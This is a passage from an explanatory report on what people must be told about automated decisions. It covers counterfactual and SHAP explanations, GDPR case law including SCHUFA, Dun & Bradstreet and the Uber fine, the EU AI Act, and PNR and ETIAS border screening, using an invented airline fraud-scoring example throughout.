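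The advice would work equally well for a smuggler, because none of the changes recommended for the invented score would make anyone stop smuggling. Barocas and colleagues describe gaming as a mismatch between features and actions. A lender who advises a borrower to reduce a debt expects the borrower to repay it, but there may be other ways to lower the recorded figure.

This could make the rule less useful. Earlier we supposed that one in 10,000 late cash buyers was smuggling something. If half of those smugglers learned to buy early and the honest travellers changed nothing, the rate would fall to about one in 20,000. Officers would question about as many innocent people and catch half as many smugglers.

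How well secrecy prevents evasion depends on what smugglers already know. Most of them probably expect late cash purchases to be flagged, and a smuggling ring could learn a lot by sending people with nothing to hide and seeing who gets stopped. A rule based on an unexpected combination of features would be harder to guess, so disclosing it would do more damage.

Agencies can also make a model harder to game by using features that people can't change. Kothari and colleagues say that models should give fixed predictions where evasion is the concern, as in content moderation. For travellers, though, this would favour features such as nationality and place of birth over how someone bought a ticket. Honest travellers whom the model flags could then do nothing to avoid being stopped, and the model would be more likely to discriminate.

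Counterfactuals are much more useful when the record is wrong. Wachter and colleagues suggest that people can use them to decide which of their data to check for errors. Given a counterfactual about paying by card, our passenger would know to check the payment entry. It would not matter that the purchase was in the past, because only the record would have to change.

Most of the difficulties with actions don't arise here either. Correcting a typing error in the payment entry doesn't change when the passenger bought the ticket, so a causal model is usually unnecessary. Wachter and colleagues make a similar point when they defend treating errors in different features as independent. The program also shouldn't exclude features that people can't change, because a clerk can mistype a nationality or a date of birth as easily as a payment method.

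Telling the passenger about the card payment would still reveal part of the rule, but the agency could run the search for its own officers instead. When the model flags a booking, the program would list the entries whose correction would reverse the decision, and an officer would check those first. The officer could ask for the ticket receipt, see that the passenger had paid by card, and correct the entry before boarding closed.

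## What does the law require an affected person to be told?

A screening agency could use counterfactuals to catch its own typing errors without telling the passenger. Whether an operator has to tell people more depends mostly on where those people are and who made the decision. The most detailed rules come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Europe has special rules for police and border screening, so suppose instead that an airline uses the invented formula to detect ticket fraud. The software gives our passenger 80 points and cancels the ticket, and nobody at the airline looks at the booking.

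### What the GDPR provides

Articles 13 and 14 require a company to tell people, without being asked, if it makes certain automated decisions about them. Article 13 covers data the company collected from the person, and Article 14 covers data from elsewhere. The company must also give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the likely consequences. Article 15 lets people request the same information later, along with a copy of their data. The company normally has a month to reply, which is too late to save the trip but could still help our passenger claim the money back.

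Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. A company can make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on the contract or consent exception, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

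The airline would probably argue that it can't sell tickets online without automatic fraud checks. Even if a court accepted that, the passenger could insist that a person look at the cancellation.

The duty to explain the logic is tied to Article 22, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), European regulators wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be more than "a token review". An airline therefore can't avoid the rule by having a clerk approve every cancellation without reading it. If the clerk examines each booking and sometimes reinstates one, Article 22 may not apply, even though only the score brought the passenger to the clerk's attention.

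### Was there ever a right to an explanation?

For years lawyers disagreed about whether these articles entitled anyone to an explanation of a particular decision. Recital 71, part of the GDPR's introductory text, lists the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the suitable safeguards. But recitals only help courts interpret the law, and the list of safeguards in Article 22 does not include an explanation.

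In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR contained no right to explanation and required only a general account of how a system works. Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information about the logic is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights, and that requiring such information amounts to a right to explanation.

A general account might tell our passenger that the airline considers payment method, time of purchase and type of trip, while an explanation of the decision would also reveal that the payment was recorded as "cash" and that this contributed to the cancellation. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) largely settled the dispute over which is required in 2025, but it first had to decide what counts as an automated decision.

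### When is a score itself a decision?

That earlier ruling was the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked the agency to give her the data it held on her and delete the entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to list the factors or their weights because they were trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

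The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, and she went to court. The German judges saw that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could be left without an explanation. SCHUFA wouldn't owe her one because it hadn't decided anything, and the lender couldn't give her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The CJEU closed this gap by reading "decision" broadly. According to the German court's findings, banks refused nearly every applicant whose score was too low. The CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when the score plays such a determining role. It also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody complains.

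By the same reasoning, if our airline bought its fraud scores from another company and cancelled almost every booking above 60, the score would itself be a decision. The company that calculated it would have to explain it.

National courts have since applied the ruling quite narrowly. In Germany, OLG Nürnberg (2025), an appeal court, held that a score is not a decision if the recipient treats it as only one criterion. About three weeks later, another appeal court, OLG München, reached a similar result in *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring ohne Darlegung einer maßgeblich auf dem Score* (2025). It rejected a claim because the claimant had not shown that anyone had based a decision largely on the score.

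Austria's highest administrative court took the same approach in June 2026 (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019, and a lower court found that a poor score could lead the company to automatically refuse payment by invoice or instalments. The higher court overturned that judgment because the lower court had not established that any such refusal took place. The possibility of harm was not enough to entitle the man to an explanation of the score.

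This is a reasonable reading of a rule about decisions, but it can mean that people have to prove a score determined the outcome before they can demand the information that would prove it. Our passenger can easily prove that the airline cancelled the ticket, but it is harder to prove that a score caused the cancellation if the airline's email mentions only "a problem with your booking".

### Uber's suspended drivers

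In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for unlawful automated decisions affecting drivers rather than passengers, the largest penalty so far for automated decisions under the GDPR. Complaints from 171 French drivers led to the investigation, which covered events between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

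The authority found that Uber had breached Article 22 by making fully automated decisions that it prohibits, and Article 13 by not telling drivers enough about them. CNIL, the French regulator, worked on the case and lists the decisions in *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber's software temporarily blocked some drivers for suspected fraud, and blocked others temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. No human took part in these decisions, and blocked drivers could not earn anything through the app.

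Uber has appealed and disputes some of the facts. As Sterling reported for Reuters in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says it never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It also calls the fine disproportionate because low ratings led to the deactivation of only 126 European drivers in 2021. But that figure covers a single year and excludes drivers suspended for suspected fraud, such as those whose routes the software flagged as too long.

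If the decision survives the appeal, it would be relevant to a company that automatically cancels tickets for suspected fraud. But a cancelled trip is usually less serious than losing an income, so an airline could argue that it doesn't affect passengers significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. The Uber case also offers little guidance on what a good explanation contains, because the authority objected to the lack of human involvement and notice. Sterling reports that a Swiss digital rights group is separately preparing a class action to seek compensation for the drivers.

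### The ten-euro phone contract

The leading case on what an explanation must contain is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain. The agency went to court, claiming trade secrecy, and lost in 2019. It had told CK her score and said that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". Strangely, the information it sent her indicated very good credit. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, decided that the agency had told her enough.

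CK sued again, and a Viennese court appointed an expert to work out what the agency should disclose. The expert's list was demanding:

- the personal data used for each factor
- the mathematical formula
- the value that the agency assigned to CK for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

The agency should also hand over a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's score, so that she could check whether the explanation was true. The Viennese court asked the EU judges whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

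The CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. The company must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The court reasoned, much as Selbst and Powles had, that people can't properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it.

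The judges did not adopt the expert's list. Sending someone a complex formula, or describing every step in detail, would not be concise or intelligible enough. But a company can't refuse to explain anything because its system is complex. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU adds "how they have been used". That wording is helpful, but press releases aren't binding.

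As an example, the judges suggested that the Viennese court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK to what extent different data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. They also required Dun & Bradstreet to explain why the assessment behind the refusal differed from the favourable one it had sent her, so a clear explanation of a different calculation would not be enough.

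A company can't automatically refuse a request by claiming a trade secret. If it wants to keep something secret, it must show it to the regulator or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, but the judges ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary, points out that consumers still have no right to get the weights directly, only a right to have an authority consider whether they should get them.

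### What happened in Austria afterwards

Two weeks after the ruling, the Austrian data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025) wrote to the trade body for the country's credit agencies. It warned that a general description of how scoring works would probably not be enough, and that the explanation must address the individual's case. It suggested that one way to do this was to show how the score would differ if the person's data were different. It also reminded the agencies that it could fine them.

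In May 2025, the Austrian Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) applied the ruling to a credit agency in a case brought by a complainant other than CK. An earlier order in the same case, *TE Bvwg Beschluss 2024/7/1 W108 2230691-1* (2024), records what the agency had disclosed about its rating. The rating used payment history, debt collection, insolvencies, data about connected companies, and social and demographic facts such as age and training. Income, payment behaviour and line of work counted most. Young people got a worse score because the agency assumed they were more likely to default. The agency regarded anything more detailed as a trade secret.

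That is more informative than many rejection letters, but it describes a method, and the complainant still couldn't tell how the method had produced a rating of 2.02. The court ordered the agency to provide a proper explanation within four weeks, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*. The court rejected the secrecy claim because the agency had not identified specific secrets or submitted them for review, despite repeated requests. The order came almost six and a half years after the December 2018 complaint.

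The complainant's rating meant "very good creditworthiness". After the June 2026 judgment about the mail-order company, someone with that rating might not get an explanation unless they could identify a decision that went against them.

In another Austrian case, an energy company automatically refused a customer because of a score from the credit agency KSV1870. The regulator found the scoring unlawful and told both companies to explain their decisions, according to noyb (2025), the privacy group that brought the complaint. KSV1870 also had to stop scoring the man automatically without his consent. The decision was not final, and noyb expected an appeal. *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, from datenschutz notizen, reports that the regulator accepted that the energy company's own automated refusal could fall under the contract exception. It also reports a substantial fine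 in Hamburg for failing to explain automated rejections.

The regulator required KSV1870 to disclose how individual pieces of data influenced the score, in terms an average person could understand, according to PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful*. That disclosure sounds a lot like a feature attribution.

### Would a SHAP list or a counterfactual be enough?

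We can test both on our passenger's cancelled ticket. The airline could send the SHAP list from earlier, which gives 35 points for the late purchase, 25 for cash and 10 for the one-way trip, or it could send a single counterfactual about the payment method. The fourth row of the table is the judges' example, not a separate requirement.

| What the court looked for | SHAP list (35, 25, 10) | "If you had paid by card, we would not have cancelled" |
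|---|---|---|
| Concise and intelligible | Short, but easy to misread | Yes |
| Which data the company used | Yes, with this baseline | Only the payment method |
| Procedure and principles actually applied | No, it omits the combination and the threshold | No, it gives one result of applying them |
| How different data would change the result | No | Yes, for one change |
| Enough to contest the decision | Points to the cash entry, but not to what correcting it would do | Yes, if the cash entry is false |

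The SHAP list does well on the second row only because of the baseline. If the baseline were another late buyer, the list would give the late purchase zero points, even though the airline used it. The conditional version of SHAP can make the opposite error and credit a feature that the model never used. A company that sent such a list could give a false answer to the simplest question the court asked.

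The counterfactual is easy to understand and will be true as long as the airline runs the same model on the changed booking, but it may not be sufficient. The judges described such information only as transparent and intelligible enough, and elsewhere required an account of the procedure and principles. The counterfactual about the card doesn't tell the passenger that the airline also considered the one-way trip. The judges' example can still be read as approval for sending nothing else, so national courts will have to decide. Until they do, providing more is safer for a company.

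The airline could easily explain a decision made with the invented formula. It could write that it counts late purchases, cash payments and one-way trips against a booking, and adds a large penalty when late purchase and cash occur together. The letter could then say that the passenger's booking had all three and scored 80 points, that the airline cancels at 60, and that the score would have been 40 with a card payment. This would probably meet the standard, but the airline can write it only because it knows the formula.

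With a large learned model, nobody can write the middle part of that letter so confidently. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) derived requirements from several areas of European law, including the GDPR, and concluded that current explanation methods do not fully meet them, especially on correctness. Łukasz Górski has argued that technical explanations are a regulatory fiction.

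That seems a fair description of a SHAP list that a company presents as the logic of its decision, but it is too harsh on counterfactuals. If the airline states that a card payment would have saved the booking, a regulator can check this by rerunning the model. The GDPR also doesn't require post-hoc methods. A company that can't describe its model's procedure and principles could choose a simpler model, and the court's refusal to accept complexity as an excuse is a good reason to do so.

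The GDPR is most useful to passengers whose data are wrong. The judges noted that people can check the accuracy of their data through their right of access, separately from any explanation. Our passenger could use that right to find the word "cash" in their data and demand a correction, even if the airline's explanation were useless.

Passengers who object to the rule itself get less information. The airline has to explain how it applied the 30-point penalty, but the right to an explanation doesn't clearly extend to evidence that late cash buyers commit more fraud. Regulators can demand more, because a company must be able to demonstrate that it complies with the GDPR, and recital 71 calls for appropriate statistical procedures. German law also requires that the data behind a credit score can be shown to be relevant by a scientifically recognised method, but the German court in the SCHUFA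 case doubted that this law was compatible with the GDPR.

Campaigners want some of this information made public. Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work*, published in March 2026, proposes a register of every algorithm that a company uses to manage workers. Each entry would give the algorithm's purpose, why the company chose it over other options, and the importance and source of its inputs. A similar register for passengers would let them question a rule before it was used against them.

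### The AI Act and decisions that involve a human

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to explanation. It covers decisions an organisation bases on output from a high-risk AI system in one of the areas the Act lists, such as credit scoring, recruitment, policing and border control. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

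A person covered by Article 86 of the EU AI Act can ask the organisation that used the AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so someone who can't use the GDPR because an official reviewed the case may still be able to use Article 86. Learning the system's role could show how much the official relied on it.

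The right has wide exceptions. It doesn't cover AI that is a safety component of critical infrastructure, including road traffic management. EU or national law can restrict it, which matters particularly for policing and borders. It also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The list of high-risk areas doesn't include ticket fraud or self-driving cars, which have their own approval rules. Software that only follows rules written by people generally falls outside the Act's definition of AI, so a hand-written screening rule might not be covered either.

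Under the original timetable, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment in July postponed the duties for high-risk systems in the listed areas to December 2027, and it is unclear whether the right to an explanation was postponed too. Those duties are in the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, while Article 86 is in a later chapter on enforcement, which suggests that the right already applies. An operator could argue that the provision defining high-risk systems is in the postponed chapter, so no system counts as high-risk yet and the right does not yet apply to any.

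Even if the right already applies, it will be hard to use before December 2027. The postponed duties include telling people that a high-risk system helped to make a decision about them, and the developer's duty to give organisations the information they need to understand the system's output. Until then, a traveller might not know that a system was involved, and the organisation might not be able to explain its output.

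In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed loosening Article 22 of the GDPR by rewriting it as a list of situations in which companies may make solely automated decisions. A decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would strengthen the airline's argument for automatic fraud checks. In October 2026, Rijo still described the original Article 22 as the law in force. The rewritten article would leave Article 15 in place, so the passenger could still ask how the software had reached its result.

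### Britain and the United States

Britain has already loosened its version. Since 5 February 2026, companies there have been free to make significant decisions automatically if they provide safeguards, according to Rijo. These are similar to the EU's, in that a company must tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Our passenger could no longer argue that the airline had no right to automate the cancellation, but could still demand that a person review it. British courts may consider the Dun & Bradstreet ruling but don't have to follow it, because it came after Brexit.

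The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, but its rules on credit are older and in one respect stronger, because they apply whether a person or a computer made the decision. An applicant doesn't have to prove that the process was solely automated. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, it isn't enough for the lender to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

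The notices can still contain very little information. The official commentary on the regulation suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A SHAP list reduced to the names of its top four features would therefore fit the American format much better than the European one. But Cheon and colleagues found that such lists often contain no feature that an applicant could change on its own to get approved.

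California will go further from 1 January 2027, when businesses there take on new duties for automated decisions. These rules cover significant decisions about finance, housing, education, employment and healthcare, which do not include cancelling a plane ticket.

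## What are air passengers told when European screening flags them?

When a European government flags a booking, it works under the PNR Directive, a 2016 EU law on using booking data against terrorism and serious crime. The ordinary GDPR rules for companies don't apply. A separate law on police data gives people a right to see their records, but lets authorities restrict that right for public or national security. Wernick and colleagues point out that passengers find out about the screening only if someone stops them at the airport.

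### From the booking to the gate

Airlines send the booking data for every flight into or out of the EU to a national office called a passenger information unit, once a day or two before departure and again when the flight closes. Somebody who buys a ticket on the day of the flight therefore appears only in the second batch, and officers may not meet them until they land.

The directive lists 19 kinds of data, including payment details. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022), usually called *Ligue des droits humains*, limits payment details to how the passenger paid for the ticket. These can still include the fact that the passenger paid in cash.

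The unit's computer runs two checks. It compares names and documents with police databases, which the judges limited to databases on people or objects that are sought or under alert. It also compares the booking with "pre-determined criteria", which are profiles meant to pick out criminals the police don't yet know about. An official then reviews each hit. If the official confirms a hit, the unit passes it to the police, customs or border guards, who decide whether to stop the passenger.

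Germany publishes unusually detailed figures, which heise online's *BKA* takes from a government answer to a parliamentary question.

| Germany, 2024 | Number |
|---|---|
| Passengers screened | 153.7 million |
| Hits from databases | 207,409 |
| Hits from patterns | 6,831 |
| Cases passed on after review | 89,982 |
| Cases passed on that concerned objects | 67,059 |
| Arrests | 1,525 |

Only about 3 per cent of the hits came from patterns. In the other cases, a name or document resembled an entry in a database. An official could tell the passenger this in one sentence, and a feature attribution would add nothing. It is harder to decide what to tell someone like our passenger, whose way of buying a ticket matched a profile.

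### Half a million false positives

The estimate of 500,000 false positives a year assumes that screening wrongly flags one innocent passenger in a thousand. Calling this "99.9 per cent accuracy" is imprecise. If only one passenger in 100,000 were a wanted criminal, a system that never flagged anybody would be 99.999 per cent accurate.

What matters to a flagged passenger is how likely a flag is to be right. Let p be the share of passengers who are being sought, s the share of those people whom the system flags, and f the share of innocent passengers it flags. The chance that a flagged passenger is one of the people sought is:

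sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

Suppose that 5,000 of 500 million passengers are being sought (an invented number) and that the system flags 99.9 per cent of them.

| Innocent passengers flagged | False positives | True positives | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 500,000 | 4,995 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50,000 | 4,995 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,995 | 50% |

The base rate fallacy is the mistake of overlooking how rare the people sought are. For even half of its flags to be correct, the system would have to flag innocent people at a rate as low as the share of passengers being sought.

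Real figures are also poor, though not always as poor as those in the first row. In Austria's first months of screening in 2019, the computer produced about 490 hits a day, but officials had confirmed only 51 matches by mid-May, according to EDRi's *Why EU passenger surveillance fails its purpose* (2019). Across the EU in 2018 and 2019, individual review showed that at least five in six of the people flagged were wrong matches, according to European Commission figures that the CJEU cited. Even a confirmed match means only that the passenger, or their passport, is the one in the database, not that the passenger is a terrorist.

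German reviewers discarded about 124,000 hits in 2024, or one for every 1,240 passengers. That is close to the assumed one in a thousand, so the estimate of 500,000 seems to be the right order of magnitude. An official clears most wrong hits at a desk, so most of these innocent passengers are not questioned at airports. They lose some privacy without noticing.

Patterns account for far fewer hits. Korff (2021) wrote in *Opinion on the Passenger Name Record CJEU case* that patterns wrongly label "tens, perhaps hundreds of thousands" of innocent travellers. At Germany's rate, 500 million passengers would produce about 22,000 pattern hits, which fits only the low end of that range. Other countries may use patterns more heavily, and they don't have to report how many of their hits are false.

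### How many false alarms will people accept?

In April 2023, Wernick and colleagues asked 1,550 adults in Finland whether they put catching criminals or protecting innocent passengers' privacy first. About half were asked about air travel and half about ferries. Each person read a scenario in which a computer had flagged some of 200 passengers, and police had then found that between one and 30 of those flagged were innocent and up to four were criminals. The researchers inferred that someone who chose security when shown ten false alarms would accept more than ten, and that someone who chose privacy would accept fewer.

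They estimated from these answers that people would tolerate false alarms for 12.9 per cent of air passengers and 11.1 per cent of ferry passengers. Women accepted more false alarms than men in both cases. The figure for air travel is over a hundred times the rate of one in a thousand used in the estimate of 500,000. Wernick and colleagues calculate that checking so many people would take about 140,000 manual reviews a day across the EU.

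The survey is weak evidence of public consent, though a screening agency could cite it as such. Respondents' tolerance did not measurably depend on whether the computer had caught four criminals or none, so they probably were not weighing the harms against the benefits. The scenario also assumed that police always recognise an innocent passenger, and it described the harm as a loss of privacy, not a missed flight. Only 2.1 per cent of respondents said they belonged to an ethnic group that faces discrimination in Finland. Wernick and colleagues suggest that Finns' high trust in the police and a feeling that false alarms happen to other people may explain the result.

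The survey also asked whether it is acceptable to flag people whose travel resembles that of criminals, for example because they book at the last minute or pay in cash. Respondents found this more acceptable for flights than for ferries, although a late cash purchase is no better evidence of crime when the ticket is for a flight.

### What the reviewer has to check

The judges in *Ligue des droits humains* called the number of false positives "fairly substantial" but upheld the directive. They reasoned that the system had already helped to identify dangerous passengers, and that its suitability depended mainly on human review. Before the ruling, Korff had objected that the evidence of success was essentially member states saying that the system worked.

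The judgment therefore requires the unit to review every hit individually, both to remove false positives and to exclude discriminatory results. The unit may not pass on a hit unless the review finds something that could support a reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime. Countries must give reviewers clear rules and objective criteria, and the units must keep records so that others can check the work. If the reviewer's conclusion differs from the automated result, the police must prefer the reviewer's conclusion. They may not base a decision that seriously affects someone on the automated result alone.

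Taken seriously, this would help our passenger a good deal. We supposed earlier that 9,999 of every 10,000 late cash buyers are innocent, so it is hard to see how matching that profile could by itself amount to reasonable suspicion. The invented formula is also defective because it only adds points, and the judges said that criteria must take account of "exonerating" circumstances as well as incriminating ones. Criteria may draw on how people prepare for and make a journey, which would include how they pay, but may not disadvantage people of a particular ethnicity or religion, even indirectly.

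However, the reviewer works mostly from the booking and the databases, without documents such as a wedding invitation. If the booking wrongly lists the payment as cash, the reviewer sees the same false entry that the computer used. The review would catch that error only if someone checked the entry with the airline or the passenger.

In Verfassungsblog's *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (2023), Christian Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula question whether officials can engage properly with thousands of false matches. They also cite research suggesting that people accept a computer's advice more readily when it agrees with their prejudices. The number of hits may be the smaller problem, since Germany's federal police have 93 posts for this work, or about ten hits per post each working day if everyone reviews them. Prejudice is harder to rule out, because a reviewer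 who wrongly confirms a hit on a member of a distrusted minority may never learn of the mistake.

### Understanding criteria without seeing them

Paragraph 210 of the judgment comes closest to a right to an explanation. The authorities must explain to the person how the criteria and the software work, so that the person can decide "with full knowledge of the relevant facts" whether to sue. But they don't necessarily have to show the person the criteria during the administrative procedure.

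These two statements are hard to reconcile. An official could tell our passenger that the computer looks for unusual ways of buying tickets, that the booking matched one of its profiles, and that a colleague reviewed the match. That would describe how the system works without revealing the criteria, but it would not prompt the passenger to question the word "cash", so they could hardly decide with full knowledge of the facts. An official who added that the payment method had counted would reveal part of one criterion, but would also let the passenger produce a card statement.

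The precedent the judges cited supports the fuller answer. In that 2020 case, the Netherlands refused visas because other EU countries objected. The CJEU required the Dutch authorities to name the objecting country and the specific ground, with the essence of its reasons where appropriate. The applicants were therefore entitled to reasons for their own refusals, not just a description of how visa checks work.

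Passengers who sue can learn more. Under paragraph 211, the court must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence for the decision, including the criteria and how the programs apply them. The passenger must be able to examine them too, except where state security is at risk. This is a much stronger right than the CJEU gave CK in the phone contract case, where a company could ask a regulator or court to keep trade secrets from her. But the passenger has to sue first, relying on an explanation that may leave out the decisive fact. The security exception could also be broad in practice, since fighting terrorism is one of the system's two purposes.

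It is also unclear whether the authorities have to tell passengers about a hit. Thönnes and Vavoula read paragraph 210 as implying that they must, at least when a reviewer has confirmed the hit, but neither the directive nor most national laws expressly require it. Without notice of the hit, a passenger whom officers pick for a "random" bag search has no reason to ask for an explanation.

### Are learned models still allowed?

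In paragraph 194, the judges held that the word "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights "without human intervention or review". In paragraph 195, they also objected that, because AI is opaque, it might be impossible to understand why a program flagged someone, and the person could then lose the right to an effective remedy. Human review would become pointless too, since the reviewer would have no explanation to check.

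Some commentators took this as a ban on machine learning in PNR screening. Thönnes disagreed two days after the judgment, in *A Directive altered beyond recognition* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), arguing that the judges prohibited only systems that rewrite their own criteria without supervision or are too opaque to challenge. In Thönnes's view, the prohibition may cover most AI software of the time, but a security agency could avoid it by choosing a system that gives satisfactory reasons or has people involved in its training. A later Verfassungsblog post (2023) also ties the prohibition to whether humans can understand the output. Wernick and colleagues also report that explainable systems open to human intervention could comply.

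The narrower reading fits the wording better. Most machine-learning models keep the same weights from when an agency has trained and tested them until the next version, so if officials approve each version, nothing changes without human review. Paragraph 194 would then not apply, but paragraph 195 still could, because a model with millions of fixed weights is as hard to understand as one whose weights keep changing.

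A SHAP list for each hit should not be enough to meet that objection. The list depends on a baseline that the agency chooses, and it can mislead the reviewer about what would happen if an entry were corrected. The judges wanted passengers to be able to challenge the criteria as discriminatory, but Slack and colleagues showed that a model can discriminate by race while its SHAP explanations look harmless. A small decision tree that officials can read from top to bottom would be a much better answer to the objection.

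A third possibility is that a machine-learning model searches old bookings for patterns and an official writes the useful ones down as rules. The directive already lets the units analyse booking data to update their criteria or create new ones. The resulting rules would be readable and fixed in advance, so they would probably be lawful if they met the other requirements. They could still be nonintuitive in Selbst and Barocas's sense, so the reviewer might know exactly which rule a passenger had matched without knowing why matching it should indicate a crime.

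### What would an ETIAS refusal say?

A traveller flagged by passenger name record (PNR) screening may get no written decision. Under ETIAS, the travel authorisation for visitors who don't need a visa, every refused applicant would at least get a notice.

Applicants will fill in an online form with their identity, address, education and type of job, and answer questions about criminal convictions, stays in war zones and past orders to leave a country. The software then compares the form with EU, Europol and Interpol databases, a watchlist and a set of screening rules. The ETIAS Regulation of 2018 openly calls these rules an algorithm for profiling. They combine some of the following features to indicate a risk of crime, illegal immigration or epidemic disease:

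- age range, sex and nationality
- country and city of residence
- level of education
- type of job

The rules may not be based on sex or age alone, and they may not use race, religion or certain other characteristics at all. A unit at Frontex, the EU's border agency, sets the indicators, partly from statistics on groups with unusually high rates of overstaying or being refused entry. An applicant can therefore come under suspicion because of what other people of the same nationality and age did.

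If nothing matches, the software issues the authorisation automatically. If there is a match, the central unit first checks that it is genuine, and then an official in one of the participating countries handles the application manually. The official can ask for documents or, in exceptional cases, an interview. The regulation forbids automatic refusals based on the screening rules and requires an individual risk assessment in every case. In principle, applicants can therefore supply evidence about themselves before the decision, which our passenger could not do at the gate.

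The official must refuse an applicant who:

- used a travel document reported as lost, stolen, misappropriated or invalidated
- poses a security, illegal immigration or high epidemic risk
- is under an alert for refusing entry
- failed to answer a request for information or attend an interview

Serious doubts about the truth of the application are a further ground.

The notice has to state which of these grounds applies, which country refused, how to appeal, and the deadline for appealing. The first ground is easy to act on, because someone whose passport was wrongly reported as stolen knows what to prove. "Illegal immigration risk" is much harder to act on. The regulation doesn't expressly require the notice to mention that a screening rule flagged the applicant, which features matched, or why the official agreed. An applicant who selected the wrong job from the list might never connect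 the mistake with the refusal.

A counterfactual explanation would reveal such a mistake, just as it would reveal the false cash entry. It would give little help to people whose forms were correct, since few would change their job or city to visit Paris. Applicants could most easily avoid a match by lying about their education or work, which gives the authorities an understandable reason to withhold the rules. A refusal doesn't automatically count against a later application, but the same honest answers will produce another match if the rule still applies.

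Applicants must appeal in the country that refused them, under that country's law. They will usually be abroad and may need a lawyer who works in another language, even if the trip was only a holiday. If a second country supplied the information behind a match, the official must consult that country and refuse the application if it gives a reasoned negative opinion. In the visa case, the CJEU held that courts in the refusing country could not examine whether another country's objection was justified. If the same applies to ETIAS, an applicant might win an explanation in one country and still have to challenge the reason for the refusal in another.

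Thönnes and Vavoula argue that the PNR judgment contains standards for other systems that predict threats from large amounts of data, including ETIAS. If courts agree, telling applicants only the ground for refusal would not be enough when the refusal is based on a screening rule. Applicants would have to be able to understand how the rules work well enough to decide whether to appeal, and a court would have to be able to see the rules.

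No court has considered an ETIAS refusal, because the system isn't running. The EU postponed the launch indefinitely in August 2026, according to Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026). In October, Corry reported that the application portal was still closed, and that Frontex and a travel agents' association had found more than 150 fraudulent websites aimed at would-be applicants.

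Airline staff will often be the first people a refused traveller asks, since they have to check the authorisation before boarding. They won't be able to explain a refusal, because under the ETIAS Regulation carriers receive only an "OK" or "NOT OK" answer.

### The AI Act at the border

The AI Act classifies many police and border systems as high-risk, including AI that assesses whether a traveller poses a security, health or irregular migration risk. It also bans AI that predicts whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling them or assessing their personality. A screening agency could cite its officials' review of every hit as a defence, but a weak one if the reviewer has only the profile to go on.

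For passengers, the AI Act's main drawback is secrecy. Developers must register most high-risk systems in a public database, but police, migration and border systems go into a section that only the authorities can see. The Act is also more permissive than the PNR judgment, because it allows self-learning systems in law enforcement if they meet its requirements. Wernick and colleagues think the court's limits may prevail, since the Act leaves fundamental rights and data protection law intact.

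As adopted in 2024, the AI Act gives AI components of large EU databases until the end of 2030 to comply if they are in service before 2 August 2027. This covers systems such as ETIAS and the Schengen Information System, the shared database of police and border alerts. If the ETIAS launch is delayed past that date, any AI in it may lose the extension. That would matter only if the screening rules count as AI, and Frontex has told researchers that it doesn't regard the system as AI.

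## What reasons do people on the US No Fly List receive?

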